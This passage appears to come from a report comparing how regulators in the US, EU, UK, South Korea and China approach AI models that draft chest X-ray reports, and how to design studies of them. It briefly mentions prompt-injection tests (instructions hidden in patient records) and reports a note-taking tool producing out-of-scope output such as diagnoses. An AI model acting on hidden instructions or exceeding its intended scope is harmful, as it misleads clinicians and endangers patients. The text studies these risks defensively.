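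UpDoc's clearance in December 2025 supports the same conclusion. The company's software talks to patients with diabetes about adjusting their insulin, and Innolitics cites it as proof that a narrow, supervised function built on a language model can get through 510(k). Yet in September 2026 MedTech Dive, which had put questions to the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is the product's design. Innolitics says that fixed rules govern the treatment and the language model handles the conversation. If so, the part that could hurt a patient most is not generative. A drafting model can't be divided this way, because the text it generates is the medical content.

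Breakthrough device designation gives a company quicker and more frequent discussions with FDA reviewers, the chance to agree with them in advance on what data to collect, and priority review of its application. It is not partial approval, though it is easy to mistake for it, and companies do little in their press releases to prevent the confusion. Congress created the designation for devices that could provide more effective diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The device must also meet a further test, such as using breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative.

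A report-drafting model with Breakthrough Device Designation still needs the FDA's permission before it can be sold, and the FDA will expect the same evidence of safety and effectiveness as it would without the designation. The agency grants the designation early, on preliminary evidence, so it is not a finding that the device works. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read as generating "preliminary high-quality radiology report text", but this is the product's intended purpose, and the FDA has not confirmed the quality of that text.

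Regular meetings with the FDA may still be very useful here, because nobody outside the agency knows what tests a drafting tool will have to pass. Three companies can now present their study designs to the same reviewers. None had announced an authorisation by early December 2026.

### A discussion paper, not a rule

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not set out what evidence the agency expects in future applications. Companies that apply now would therefore face the existing rules. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

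Formal policy on generative AI devices could be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the new discussion paper with the FDA's work on earlier AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019, reached an action plan in 2021 and produced the main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, FDA reviewers made policy case by case. They accepted the first plans for pre-agreed software updates in 2020, before Congress had written that power into law. The first authorisation of a drafting tool could likewise set the standard before any guidance exists.

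### Placing a chest X-ray drafter on the two axes

In the paper, the FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative device on two axes. The first is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second axis is how badly a patient could be hurt if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

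Software with the same degree of autonomy can carry different levels of risk. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on changing an insulin dose is high risk, though both are only information. Software that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that ordered a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even if both acted on their own.

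A drafting tool is awkward to place because its sentences do different jobs. A reasonable placement might look like this:

| What the tool writes, and who uses it | Activity | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Mild scoliosis", checked by a radiologist | Information, non-directive | Limited |
| "Recommend chest CT for the nodule", checked by a radiologist | Information, action-directing | Moderate to severe: an unnecessary scan, or a cancer found late |
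| "Right lower lobe pneumonia", checked by a radiologist | Supervised action, if the FDA treats it as a diagnosis | Moderate to severe |
| "No pneumothorax", used by an emergency doctor before a radiologist signs | Supervised action, with a weaker supervisor | Severe |
| "Normal chest", sent out with no doctor reading the X-ray | Fully autonomous action | Severe |

The third row is the most contentious. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA gives assigning a clinical diagnosis as an example of taking action, which would put most drafts in the supervised category. Companies will probably argue that a draft is only information for a specialist who can see the image. The category matters because the FDA would ask for more evidence as the risk rises. Since a single product can produce any of these sentences, its worst plausible error should determine its place, and for a chest X-ray that is a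 missed emergency. A drafting model whose output a radiologist checks would then be in the middle of the activity axis and near the top of the harm axis.

Rewording the drafts would not change the tool's risk level much. Even if a company deleted every "recommend", a radiologist who reads "8 mm nodule" will still think of a CT. Hall Render reports that the FDA considers that an output can direct an action without using such words. Measurements could also raise a tool's risk, because the FDA is considering placing functions higher on the harm axis when the user can't easily check their results. A radiologist can remeasure a nodule in seconds, so this concern applies more to the emergency doctor.

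*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the established standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On that view, a supervised tool is safer because the supervisor makes harm less likely. For drafts, that depends on how many errors radiologists catch, and in the studies described earlier they caught anywhere from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. If the FDA gives every signed draft the same credit for supervision, it will have assumed an answer to the most important question, which is how many errors radiologists catch.

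Covington notes that the FDA has not yet connected the grid to device Classes I to III, or said how much testing each part of the grid would require.

### The ten benchmarking elements

Under the FDA's "competency-based" approach to review before sale, a company would first benchmark its device on a large set of tests that involve no live patient care, then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Eglovitch reports that the FDA would test the final product as users will get it, not just the foundation model. A company therefore could not base its application on the model's exam scores.

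Innolitics lists ten elements, and the company and the FDA would choose the ones that suit the product. The right-hand column gives one way to apply each element to a model that drafts chest X-ray reports.

| Element | Possible test for a chest X-ray drafter |
|---|---|
| Recognising and escalating emergencies | Puts a large pneumothorax at the top of the draft without treating every faint shadow as urgent |
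| Staying within scope | Declines an abdominal X-ray, and ignores an instruction hidden in the patient's record |
| Calibration and deferral | Writes "possible" only when it is uncertain |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Describes what is in the image, in terms that radiologists use |
| Gathering and analysing information | Continues after the first finding and uses the earlier X-ray |
| Quantities and measurement | Gets the size of a nodule or the position of a tube right |
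| Communication and comprehension | Uses wording that doesn't encourage the reader to accept it unchecked |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Gives the same findings when the request is reworded |
| Performance in subgroups | Works as well on women, frail patients and portable X-rays |
| Agentic competencies | Applies only if the tool opens studies or sends alerts by itself |

The FDA seems to have had chatbots in mind. Much of what it wants to probe, according to Innolitics' summary, concerns follow-up questions, long conversations and emotional manipulation, and none of the ten elements is specifically about reading an image. Image reading, a vision model's weakest point, would have to fit under task fidelity or robustness. The image-swap test that Lotfinia and colleagues used would suit either.

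Companies would fix their methods and pass marks in advance and use adjudicators independent of both themselves and the model's developer. The FDA also warns that models may have seen public benchmarks in training or already mastered them, and that the benchmarks may not resemble real patients. It asks whether qualified outside bodies could maintain the test sets and run some of the assessment. That would let reviewers compare products on the same test, which would stay useful only if nobody trained models on it.

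One of the adjudicators could be a language model. Innolitics proposes having people label 1,000 reports to train a judge that then grades the rest. Engineers and radiologists would audit its work and would need to accept more than 95% of its grades. Serious errors are uncommon, so even a judge that accurate could inflate the measured error rate. If 500 of 10,000 drafts contain a serious error, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad drafts would flag 475 of the bad ones and 475 of the 9,500 good ones. The measured error rate would be 9.5% when the true rate is 5%. A company can correct for this if people check a random sample, which Innolitics also recommends, but the corrected rate then depends heavily on that sample.

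Where no single answer is right, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". AIRead's results in Seoul suggest that it would make fewer serious misses than the median radiologist but more false findings, so someone has to decide beforehand how many false findings are acceptable for each pneumonia caught.

### Five ways to confirm the results

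The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in clinical use, and it describes five ways to find out, which Innolitics gives in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

- retrospective evaluation on real patients' data
- shadow deployment
- interactions with trained actors playing patients
- clinicians' judgement of the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing its source
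- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Actors playing patients are of little use for testing a drafting tool, since patients never talk to the software. Archived cases, shadow deployment and clinicians' ratings can all show how good the drafts are, but they may not reveal how many of the tool's errors end up in signed reports.

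A reader study would cover part of that gap. The FDA commonly recommends one for detection software, but it is not among the five by name. This may not mean much in a paper that covers everything from chatbots to stroke software, but if the agency put the list into guidance unchanged, a drafting tool could face less testing with its users than a nodule detector does.

Lenz considers the five methods reasonable and says that they have precedents with other devices. She thinks the difficulty is deciding how many cases to include and how to analyse them. The FDA concedes that such studies may be too small to prove effectiveness in the usual sense, and asks the public how to set the numbers. Lenz also objects that companies are supposed to derive their pass marks from written design requirements, but the FDA does not explain how to write requirements for a product whose output varies and may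 keep changing.

### Less certainty before sale, more checking after

On the day the paper came out, Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the agency is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if it can rely more on monitoring after sale. The paper's sentence on this trade has drawn more attention than any other. Supporters of supervised use want the agency to make the trade, and Innolitics told its readers that if they answered only one of the 26 questions, it should be the one about this.

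For monitoring, the company would periodically rerun the benchmarks against the original pass marks, and independent clinicians would review a sample of real cases. Software would check for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, scanners or the model change. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this, and recognises that somebody would have to evaluate those systems too.

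For a drafting tool, the sample of real cases is the valuable part, because the other two can miss errors that radiologists sign. Suppose a practice reads 100,000 X-rays a year with drafts and pays for a second, independent reading of 1% of them. If serious errors occur in 5%, those 1,000 readings would put the rate between roughly 3.7% and 6.4%, which is precise enough to notice a marked decline in performance. But a finding that appears in one X-ray in a thousand would turn up about once in the sample, so the practice could fail to notice that the tool never reports it. Two hundred practices of that size would together see about 200 such cases in their samples each year, so the trade improves safety only if somebody pools the results.

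The FDA's record suggests it will be cautious. In April 2026 it refused Harrison.ai's petition to exempt some detection software from 510(k) review in return for monitoring. The August idea is milder, since the FDA would still examine each product before sale. Lenz says the device centre's earlier guidance also allowed postmarket data to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the centre has been reluctant to do this. She thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, whereas the suggested tests before sale appear to fit existing procedures.

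### When somebody else changes the model

When a company builds its drafting tool on another firm's model, that firm can update the model and may change the drafts in every hospital overnight, a problem scanner makers do not have.

A company with a cleared device ordinarily has to file a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It documents smaller changes in its own quality records. Updates that the FDA has already approved under a predetermined change control plan need no new filing. Crowell & Moring advise working on the plan during product design, because it has to be part of the original application. A plan might cover retraining the model on new X-rays and the tests it must then pass. A plan for switching to the next version of a vendor's model is much harder to write, because the company doesn't know what the vendor will change or when.

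The FDA asks how companies should notice and assess such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls. A careful company would first pin the product to one version of the model and get the vendor to promise notice of updates. It would then run the product every night on a fixed set of X-rays, as Innolitics proposes. With the model's random choices switched off, the same image should give nearly the same text each time, so a sudden difference in wording is an easy way to notice that something has changed. To find out whether the drafts had become better or worse, the company would repeat the full set of benchmarks and compare the results with those from before sale. Finally, it would decide whether the change falls inside the plan, belongs in its own records, or needs the FDA's approval before hospitals get it.

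Pinning a model version works only while the vendor keeps that version running. When the vendor retires it, the company must move to a new model even if the new model's drafts are no better, and a hospital may lose the tool while the FDA reviews the replacement. A model that runs on the hospital's own computers avoids this problem, which is a stronger reason to use local models than speed.

The other difficulty is that reviewers may want to know what data a vendor trained its model on, and the vendor may not want to tell the device maker. The FDA suggests that vendors could voluntarily send it a confidential file, which device makers could cite with the vendor's permission. Hall Render says the file might include the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for subgroups of patients and a commitment to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model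 for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

The FDA asks what would motivate vendors to disclose, since they have little incentive to do so. Innolitics thinks a file could be a selling point for vendors who want medical customers. That is plausible for a firm that sells to many device makers, but a large AI company may earn too little from them to care. Harrison.ai would have less need for such a file because it develops its own radiology model.

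### What people told the FDA

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists. Patients, healthcare providers and device firms were among the commenters (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contains the most detailed objections from business. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes in principle. It objects that neither companies nor FDA reviewers could place a device on them consistently, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. The disputed third row of the table above suggests that this objection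 has merit. The Chamber also fears that the grid could become an unofficial new set of device classes, and that a small difference in where a product lands could bring a large difference in cost, leading companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform and a clear account of where it fails, so that nobody mistakes a pass for general human-like ability. GPT-5's weak X-ray drafts support this position for drafting models. The Chamber also asks for examples of when shadow deployment provides enough evidence. That request is less convincing for drafts, because radiologists would never see them in a shadow deployment.

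Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association had already called for oversight in proportion to risk. The providers are right that a small hospital cannot test a foundation model. But a developer cannot know which drafts led to a missed cancer unless the hospital tells it, so a rule that made developers solely responsible would still require data from hospitals.

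The American College of Radiology told its members in a notice that it was preparing a response on behalf of radiology. Its earlier positions suggest where it stands. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, the College argued that the agency had to update its routes to market for generative AI. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, replied that the FDA's existing powers were enough. In its reply to Harrison.ai's petition, the College also resisted the idea that clearance of a narrow tool should make it easier to market broad ones.

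The College could end up with a role in the system. According to the ACR comment on the petition, it takes part in the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists from several institutions rate draft reports written by general-purpose and radiology models. That is close to the shared testing by outside bodies that the FDA asks about. The College also already runs a registry for monitoring.

The FDA received more than 100 comments in an earlier consultation on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, MedTech Dive reported. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, and medical groups said manufacturers should do it. Industry groups opposed universal requirements and asked the FDA to use its existing rules. If device makers want lighter testing before sale, they will have to accept the monitoring that many of them opposed then, and somebody will have to pay radiologists for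 the second readings.

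## What regulators in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia require

Companies can sell a report-drafting model in other countries without waiting for the FDA. In June 2026 South Korea approved a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, based on evidence from archived cases. The European Union and the United Kingdom would regulate the same product under their general medical device rules, and China has not yet decided how to classify products built on large models.

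### The European route, step by step

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts products into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from least to most risky. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in Class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage the patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, this rule would put almost all software that drafts chest X-ray reports in Class III, because missing a pneumothorax can be fatal.

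The EU's guidance on the rule is milder, because classification also depends on how far the output determines what happens next. For a patient in a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis belongs in Class III, software that guides a clinician's decisions in Class IIb, and software that only informs the clinician in Class IIa. Software that drafts emergency department reports for a radiologist to edit and sign would probably be in Class IIb. A company selling only to outpatient clinics could argue for Class IIa. The FDA's proposed grid uses roughly the same two factors, the patient's condition and the influence of the output, but the EU already assigns a class to each combination.

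The company then applies to a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised to certify devices. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the product's technical file, and no central agency repeats this review. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to five years, that lets the company put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

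The technical file includes a clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. The company has to show that what the software reports is linked to a real medical condition, that the software reliably produces the right output from its input, and that the output is accurate and useful for the intended patients. The first part is easy for software that drafts reports, since it is well established that a white patch on an X-ray can mean pneumonia. The other two are harder, as in the United States, because a draft can contain thousands of different statements.

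The evidence can come from published studies, archived images or new patients. The MDR requires a clinical investigation only for Class III and implanted devices, with some exceptions. A Class IIb drafting tool could therefore reach European hospitals without a prospective study if its notified body found the archived cases convincing. The dispute over the tool's class thus also affects what evidence it needs. After certification, the company must keep collecting clinical data and update a safety report at least once a year.

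Outsiders have trouble judging how strict this is because the MDR requires a public summary of the clinical evidence for Class III and implanted devices, but not for Class IIb. Software with a short list of outputs has been certified. Lunit (2025) announced an MDR certificate for a chest X-ray detector that covers 12 types of abnormality, few enough for a notified body to examine one by one.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

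The EU's AI Act adds to the duties in the MDR. It classes any medical device that contains AI and needs a notified body as high-risk, which would include a drafter in Class IIa or above. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, show that the training data suit the intended patients, keep automatic logs, explain the product's limits to hospitals, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The notified body checks compliance with the Act and the MDR in the same assessment.

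Human oversight is the Act's most important requirement for draft reports. Makers must design a high-risk system so that the person supervising it can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. To meet this requirement, a company that makes drafting software might mark uncertain sentences or hide the draft until the radiologist has looked at the image. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch, so a company could formally comply by putting a warning in the manual.

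The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's summary gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law, which includes medical devices. A drafter that hospitals already use by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

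Under a smaller duty already in force, AI systems that generate text must mark it as artificial in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a set of answers from Slovenia's regulator. AI-drafted reports are generated text, though a company might claim the Act's exemption for tools that assist with standard editing. If the mark survived into the signed report, a hospital could later find every report that began as an AI draft.

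Machinery makers persuaded the EU to exempt them from applying the AI Act directly, but medical device makers did not get the same exemption. They will probably have to follow both the AI Act and medical device law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. The EU's new omnibus law lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate sector-specific rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, so device makers may have fewer duties by 2028.

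### Vara's certificate for normal mammograms

Blake (2026) wrote in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that a European certificate allows software from the Berlin company Vara to report normal breast-screening examinations without a radiologist. This is mostly right. The software is class IIb under the MDR, according to the company's release of September 2, 2026, reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026). AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* also reported the certification, both relying on the company's statement.

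Blake's figure of 32 European countries does not appear in Vara's own announcements. It may be the number of countries that accept the CE mark, which permits sale of the software but does not by itself allow screening programmes to use it. The certificate covers only organised population screening and only examinations that the software classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads all the others. Each country's screening guidelines determine whether a programme may use the software this way, and Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it straight away.

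The permission also depends on a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets the software's threshold at each site, checks for new mammography machines, system faults and changes in daily results, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these signals go outside defined limits. Advocates of supervised use want similar monitoring for draft reports, but Vara built its system before it got the certificate.

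ATMON should quickly detect a new scanner or a sudden jump in the share of normal results, but missed cancers are much harder to detect. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, radiologists would find cancer in 120 of them, and a fault makes the software close five of those cases as normal. The year's count would fall to 115, but chance alone often moves such a count by about 11 in either direction. Most of the five women would learn of their cancer only when they developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

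The company cites PRAIM, a prospective study of 461,818 women published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, as evidence. Femtech Insider reports that the study ran at 12 centres in Germany, excluded nobody, and found higher cancer detection and less work for radiologists. PRAIM was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the software, and they still read the examinations it classified as normal. It is therefore good evidence on radiologists working with the software, but only indirect evidence on what happens when no radiologist reads those examinations.

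Vara is the first company with such a certificate for breast screening, but not the first for medical imaging in general. In 2022, Oxipit got EU clearance for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*.

Neither Vara's release nor its longer account describes the product as a VLM. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a product record based on the company's own information, lists a suspicion score, an outline drawn on the image, a triage recommendation and a draft report among its outputs. The certificate depends on only one of these, the decision that an examination is clearly normal. A company can test that decision by counting the cancers among the cases closed as normal, but it cannot test a free-text report that way. The certificate shows that a European notified body will let software make one narrow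 decision alone, but it is weak evidence that such a body would accept a model that can write open-ended text.

### The United Kingdom's Airlock trials

Great Britain regulates devices under a 2002 law based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. The 2002 law was not written for software whose output varies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has therefore been testing its rules on real products in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through a product's problems together outside the normal approval process.

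The MHRA's AI Airlock pilot, which began in April 2024, included a generative tool for radiology. The agency's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* describes a function that Philips added to its PACS to summarise findings that a radiologist has already written, without interpreting the images. The second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, took seven products from 51 applications, and none of the seven drafted radiology reports. The most useful results for drafting come from TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note.

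According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the company tested two safeguards, first in a simulated environment and then in a shadow deployment. One removed hallucinated content and worked in both settings. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the model with hidden instructions. In the simulation, it greatly reduced output outside the product's intended purpose, but it had no significant effect in the shadow deployment because the doctors were not trying to manipulate the model.

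Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes contained output outside the intended purpose. Guardrails reduced this to 20%, presumably through safeguards other than the one against manipulation. For a note-taking tool, going out of scope can mean suggesting a diagnosis, which could turn an unregulated product into a medical device. A chest X-ray drafter certified to describe findings could also go out of scope by recommending antibiotics. Disclaimers did not prevent out-of-scope output in the TORTUS trial.

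The MHRA also concluded that companies should not treat human oversight as a fixed safeguard. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, so about one item in 90 was wrong. Participants in the programme's workshops expected users to check less carefully as they got used to output that good. They suggested tracking how long users spend on each review and how much they edit, as indirect signs of attention. Clinicians acknowledged they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription, and participants preferred a measure that combines the frequency and severity of errors.

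In the second phase, DeepX Health, which makes software that triages suspicious skin lesions, explored whether a change plan agreed in advance could let clinicians gradually confirm fewer of the software's results. British law doesn't yet formally provide for such plans. The same approach could one day let clinicians check only a sample of the reports a drafting tool produces, which is a good reason to settle now what evidence each reduction in checking would need.

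This work had produced no rule specific to generative devices by July 2026. MHRA states that its programme report is not formal guidance, and it gave a similar warning in its report on a February 2025 hallucination workshop. The Phase 2 report recommends new guidance on change plans and on how companies define and keep to an intended purpose. A national commission that the agency set up in September 2025 was due to recommend a new framework in 2026. The agency has also published the evidence it collected from 760 healthcare professionals, companies, patients and others, according to the Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026).

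Britain has made more progress on monitoring rules. Amendments that Parliament approved in 2024 require companies to monitor all devices more actively after sale. The MHRA concedes that these rules are still written for problems that appear as identifiable incidents, and a slow decline in a model's accuracy may never cause one.

A company with a model that drafts chest X-ray reports would therefore face the same device classes and evidence requirements as before, but the regulator now knows which questions to ask. The company could also use an EU certificate, which Great Britain accepts.

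### South Korea's approval of a report-drafting model

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) published guidance on generative AI medical devices in January 2025. The law firm Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the world. The guidance covers the scope of the rules, worked examples, risk management over the product's life and performance evaluation, according to slides from MFDS (2025).

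Under the guidance, software that writes a treatment plan from a patient's records is a medical device, as is software that detects early Parkinson's disease from a voice recording and writes a summary. Software that only summarises records or turns a consultation into notes is not a device, so a tool such as TORTUS might need no approval if it did nothing else. Software that drafts chest X-ray reports interprets an image for diagnosis, so it clearly needs approval.

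The ministry also regulates a product's foundation model as part of the device if the product contains its own. If the product calls an outside model instead, the ministry regulates only the application, because the model's developer can upgrade it without the device maker's consent. This approach is practical, but it doesn't solve the problem of outside updates.

An applicant has to explain how the model works, name its software version and operating environment, and include warnings, such as the need for a clinician's review. The applicant must also test the model's output with measures designed for language models, then show that the model works clinically. For the clinical evaluation, the ministry suggests scoring systems such as RADPEER, which Lim and colleagues used in Seoul.

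Two Korean companies have entered this system with software that drafts radiology reports. In April 2025, Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, received the country's first permission for a trial of generative software that drafts X-ray reports (Yoo, 2025, *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*). Deepnoid moved faster. Asia Business Daily's *Deepnoid Receives MFDS Approval for Clinical Trial Plan of Generative AI 'M4CXR'* covered the permission for its trial in August 2025. The newspaper reported that by late November the trial was complete and the ministry had named M4CXR an innovative medical device, the first generative product in its group.

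The ministry approved M4CXR in June 2026 as a Class 3 device, the second-highest of Korea's four classes. Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*, reports that M4CXR drafts text on normal findings and 41 types of abnormality. The trial was multicentre but retrospective. The company compared the rate of wrong diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with that in radiologists' reports and found the drafts "not inferior". The result held at every hospital, in every age group, and for outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people being screened.

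A non-inferior product can still be worse than the one it is compared with. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they will tolerate, and the product passes if the data rule out anything worse. Suppose radiologists are wrong in 10% of cases and the margin is three percentage points. A model that is wrong in 11%, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way, would pass because even 12.5% is below the limit of 13%, though it would probably be slightly worse than the radiologists. Kim gives neither the error rates nor the margin for M4CXR.

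The standard a model must meet also depends on which radiologists' reports it is compared with. Routine reports contain many omissions. Lim and colleagues counted all clinically significant disagreements, including those the raters thought understandable, and found them in 30.3% of ratings of the hospital's reports, 20.3% for AIRead and 27.9% for MedGemma. MedGemma, an open model that nobody sells as a radiology product, might therefore have passed a non-inferiority test against routine reports in that hospital, although raters found hallucinations far more often in its reports than in the radiologists'.

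M4CXR's trial tested the model alone. It did not measure whether radiologists catch the model's errors, although their review is the reason for treating its text as preliminary. Korean specialists were more cautious than the regulator. For the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, 20 thoracic radiologists tried the KARA-CXR drafting tool on 60 cases and then answered repeated rounds of questions. They agreed on a favourable answer to only two questions, both about health screening, according to *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, a blog post on the statement by jryoungw. They agreed that the tool is reliable for screening and that hospitals with radiologists can appropriately use it there if a radiologist validates each report. They reached no such agreement for emergency rooms, intensive care or any other setting. They tested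 a different, older model, so their doubts do not refute the M4CXR trial. However, people who are screened are mostly healthy, and a drafting tool's mistakes do least harm in that group.

Hospitals may start using such tools soon after approval. A scheme in force since January 26, 2026 can bring an innovative device into hospitals in as little as 80 days, while the older procedures could take more than a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Use of 'AI Medical Devices' in Hospitals Accelerated*. Jung (2026) reported in *MFDS streamlines digital medical device approvals* that the ministry also revised its rules in July to clarify when a digital device needs clinical trial data.

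### China's unsettled category

Zhang and Yan (2026) counted 154 approved AI devices in China, mostly ordinary imaging AI for radiology and CT, with four manufacturers holding 38.3% of the approvals. These products fall into Class II or Class III, the higher two of China's three device classes. For well-established kinds of algorithm, the official device catalogue sets the class, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). Under principles that the regulator issued in 2021, a less established algorithm that helps doctors reach a diagnosis goes into Class III, which would probably include a model that drafts reports.

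Products built on large models may be an exception. In *关于发布优化全生命周期监管支持高端医疗器械创新发展有关举措的公告* (2025), an announcement on support for advanced devices, China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) promised closer guidance for AI products and special review for innovative ones. It also committed to studying the "management attributes and categories" of large medical models, as China Daily's English text (2025) puts it. This means the agency had not decided whether these models are devices or, if so, which class they belong in.

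No rule specific to large models seems to have followed. The agency's review centre has since published a plan for guidelines in 2026 and 2027 that concentrates on AI, according to Cisema's *CMDE Unveils 2026–2027 Roadmap for Medical Device Registration Guidelines* (2026). China's first national standard for AI devices, which takes effect in August 2027, covers only terminology, according to Cisema's *China Releases First National Standard for Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices*. China therefore has no settled category for a report drafter, although Bai and colleagues ran their randomised trial of one there. A Chinese company with better evidence than M4CXR had could still not know which category to apply under.

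### The same drafter in five places

| Place | Likely class of a chest X-ray drafter | Evidence needed before sale | Rules specific to generative devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | IIb, possibly IIa | Clinical evaluation that a notified body accepts; archived cases may be enough | None in the MDR; the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Probably IIa | Similar to the EU's, under older rules | None yet; Airlock findings are not guidance |
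| South Korea | 3 | Tests of the model plus clinical validation; a retrospective trial was enough for M4CXR | Guidance since January 2025 |
| China | Probably III | Unsettled for large models | None yet |
| United States | Probably II, through De Novo | Unsettled | Discussion paper only |

The only approval of report-drafting software covered in this section did not rest on prospective data. Vara's certificate drew on a prospective study, so European evidence can be stronger than the legal minimum. However, that study supported software that makes a single decision rather than drafting a report.

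None of the five jurisdictions clearly requires a company to test, before selling a drafting tool, how many of the model's mistakes radiologists catch. The EU will require a design that supports oversight, the MHRA wants companies to watch for a decline in that oversight, and the Korean ministry requires a warning to users. All three rely on radiologists to catch mistakes, but a company could satisfy each of them without measuring how many are caught.

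## How to design studies that answer these questions

A company and a few partner hospitals could measure how many of a model's mistakes radiologists catch. They would need five studies, ordered so that the model's drafts stay out of patient care until the earlier results are good enough. The American College of Radiology told the FDA in December 2025 that some hospitals already run a shorter version over three to six months. They test a model on cases with known answers, move to limited use with everyday patients, and then release it to all users. This can show that a model works in that hospital, but not whether radiologists make fewer mistakes with it, because nobody compares their reports with and without the model.

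The table sets out the longer programme for a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The thresholds are examples, and each hospital would have to choose its own.

| Study | Question | Comparator | Main endpoint | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the local archive | Does the model read this hospital's X-rays about as well as its radiologists? | The radiologists' original reports | Reports with a clinically significant error | The model's error rate is clearly higher, or its sensitivity for an emergency could be below 80% |
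| Shadow deployment | Do drafts arrive on time, and does accuracy hold on new patients? | The same version's archive results | X-rays with a usable draft when the radiologist opens the study | A draft goes to the wrong patient's record, or fewer than 95% arrive in time |
| Reader study with planted errors | How many of the model's mistakes do radiologists catch? | The same readers without drafts | Seriously wrong drafts that readers correct before signing | The catch rate could be below break-even |
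| Randomised comparison in live use | Do drafts save time without adding serious errors? | Shifts without drafts | Serious errors in signed reports, then reporting time | Interim results show harm |
| Monitoring | Has performance fallen since launch? | Results at launch | Serious errors in a sample of second readings | The count crosses a limit set in advance |

### Decisions to make before the first X-ray

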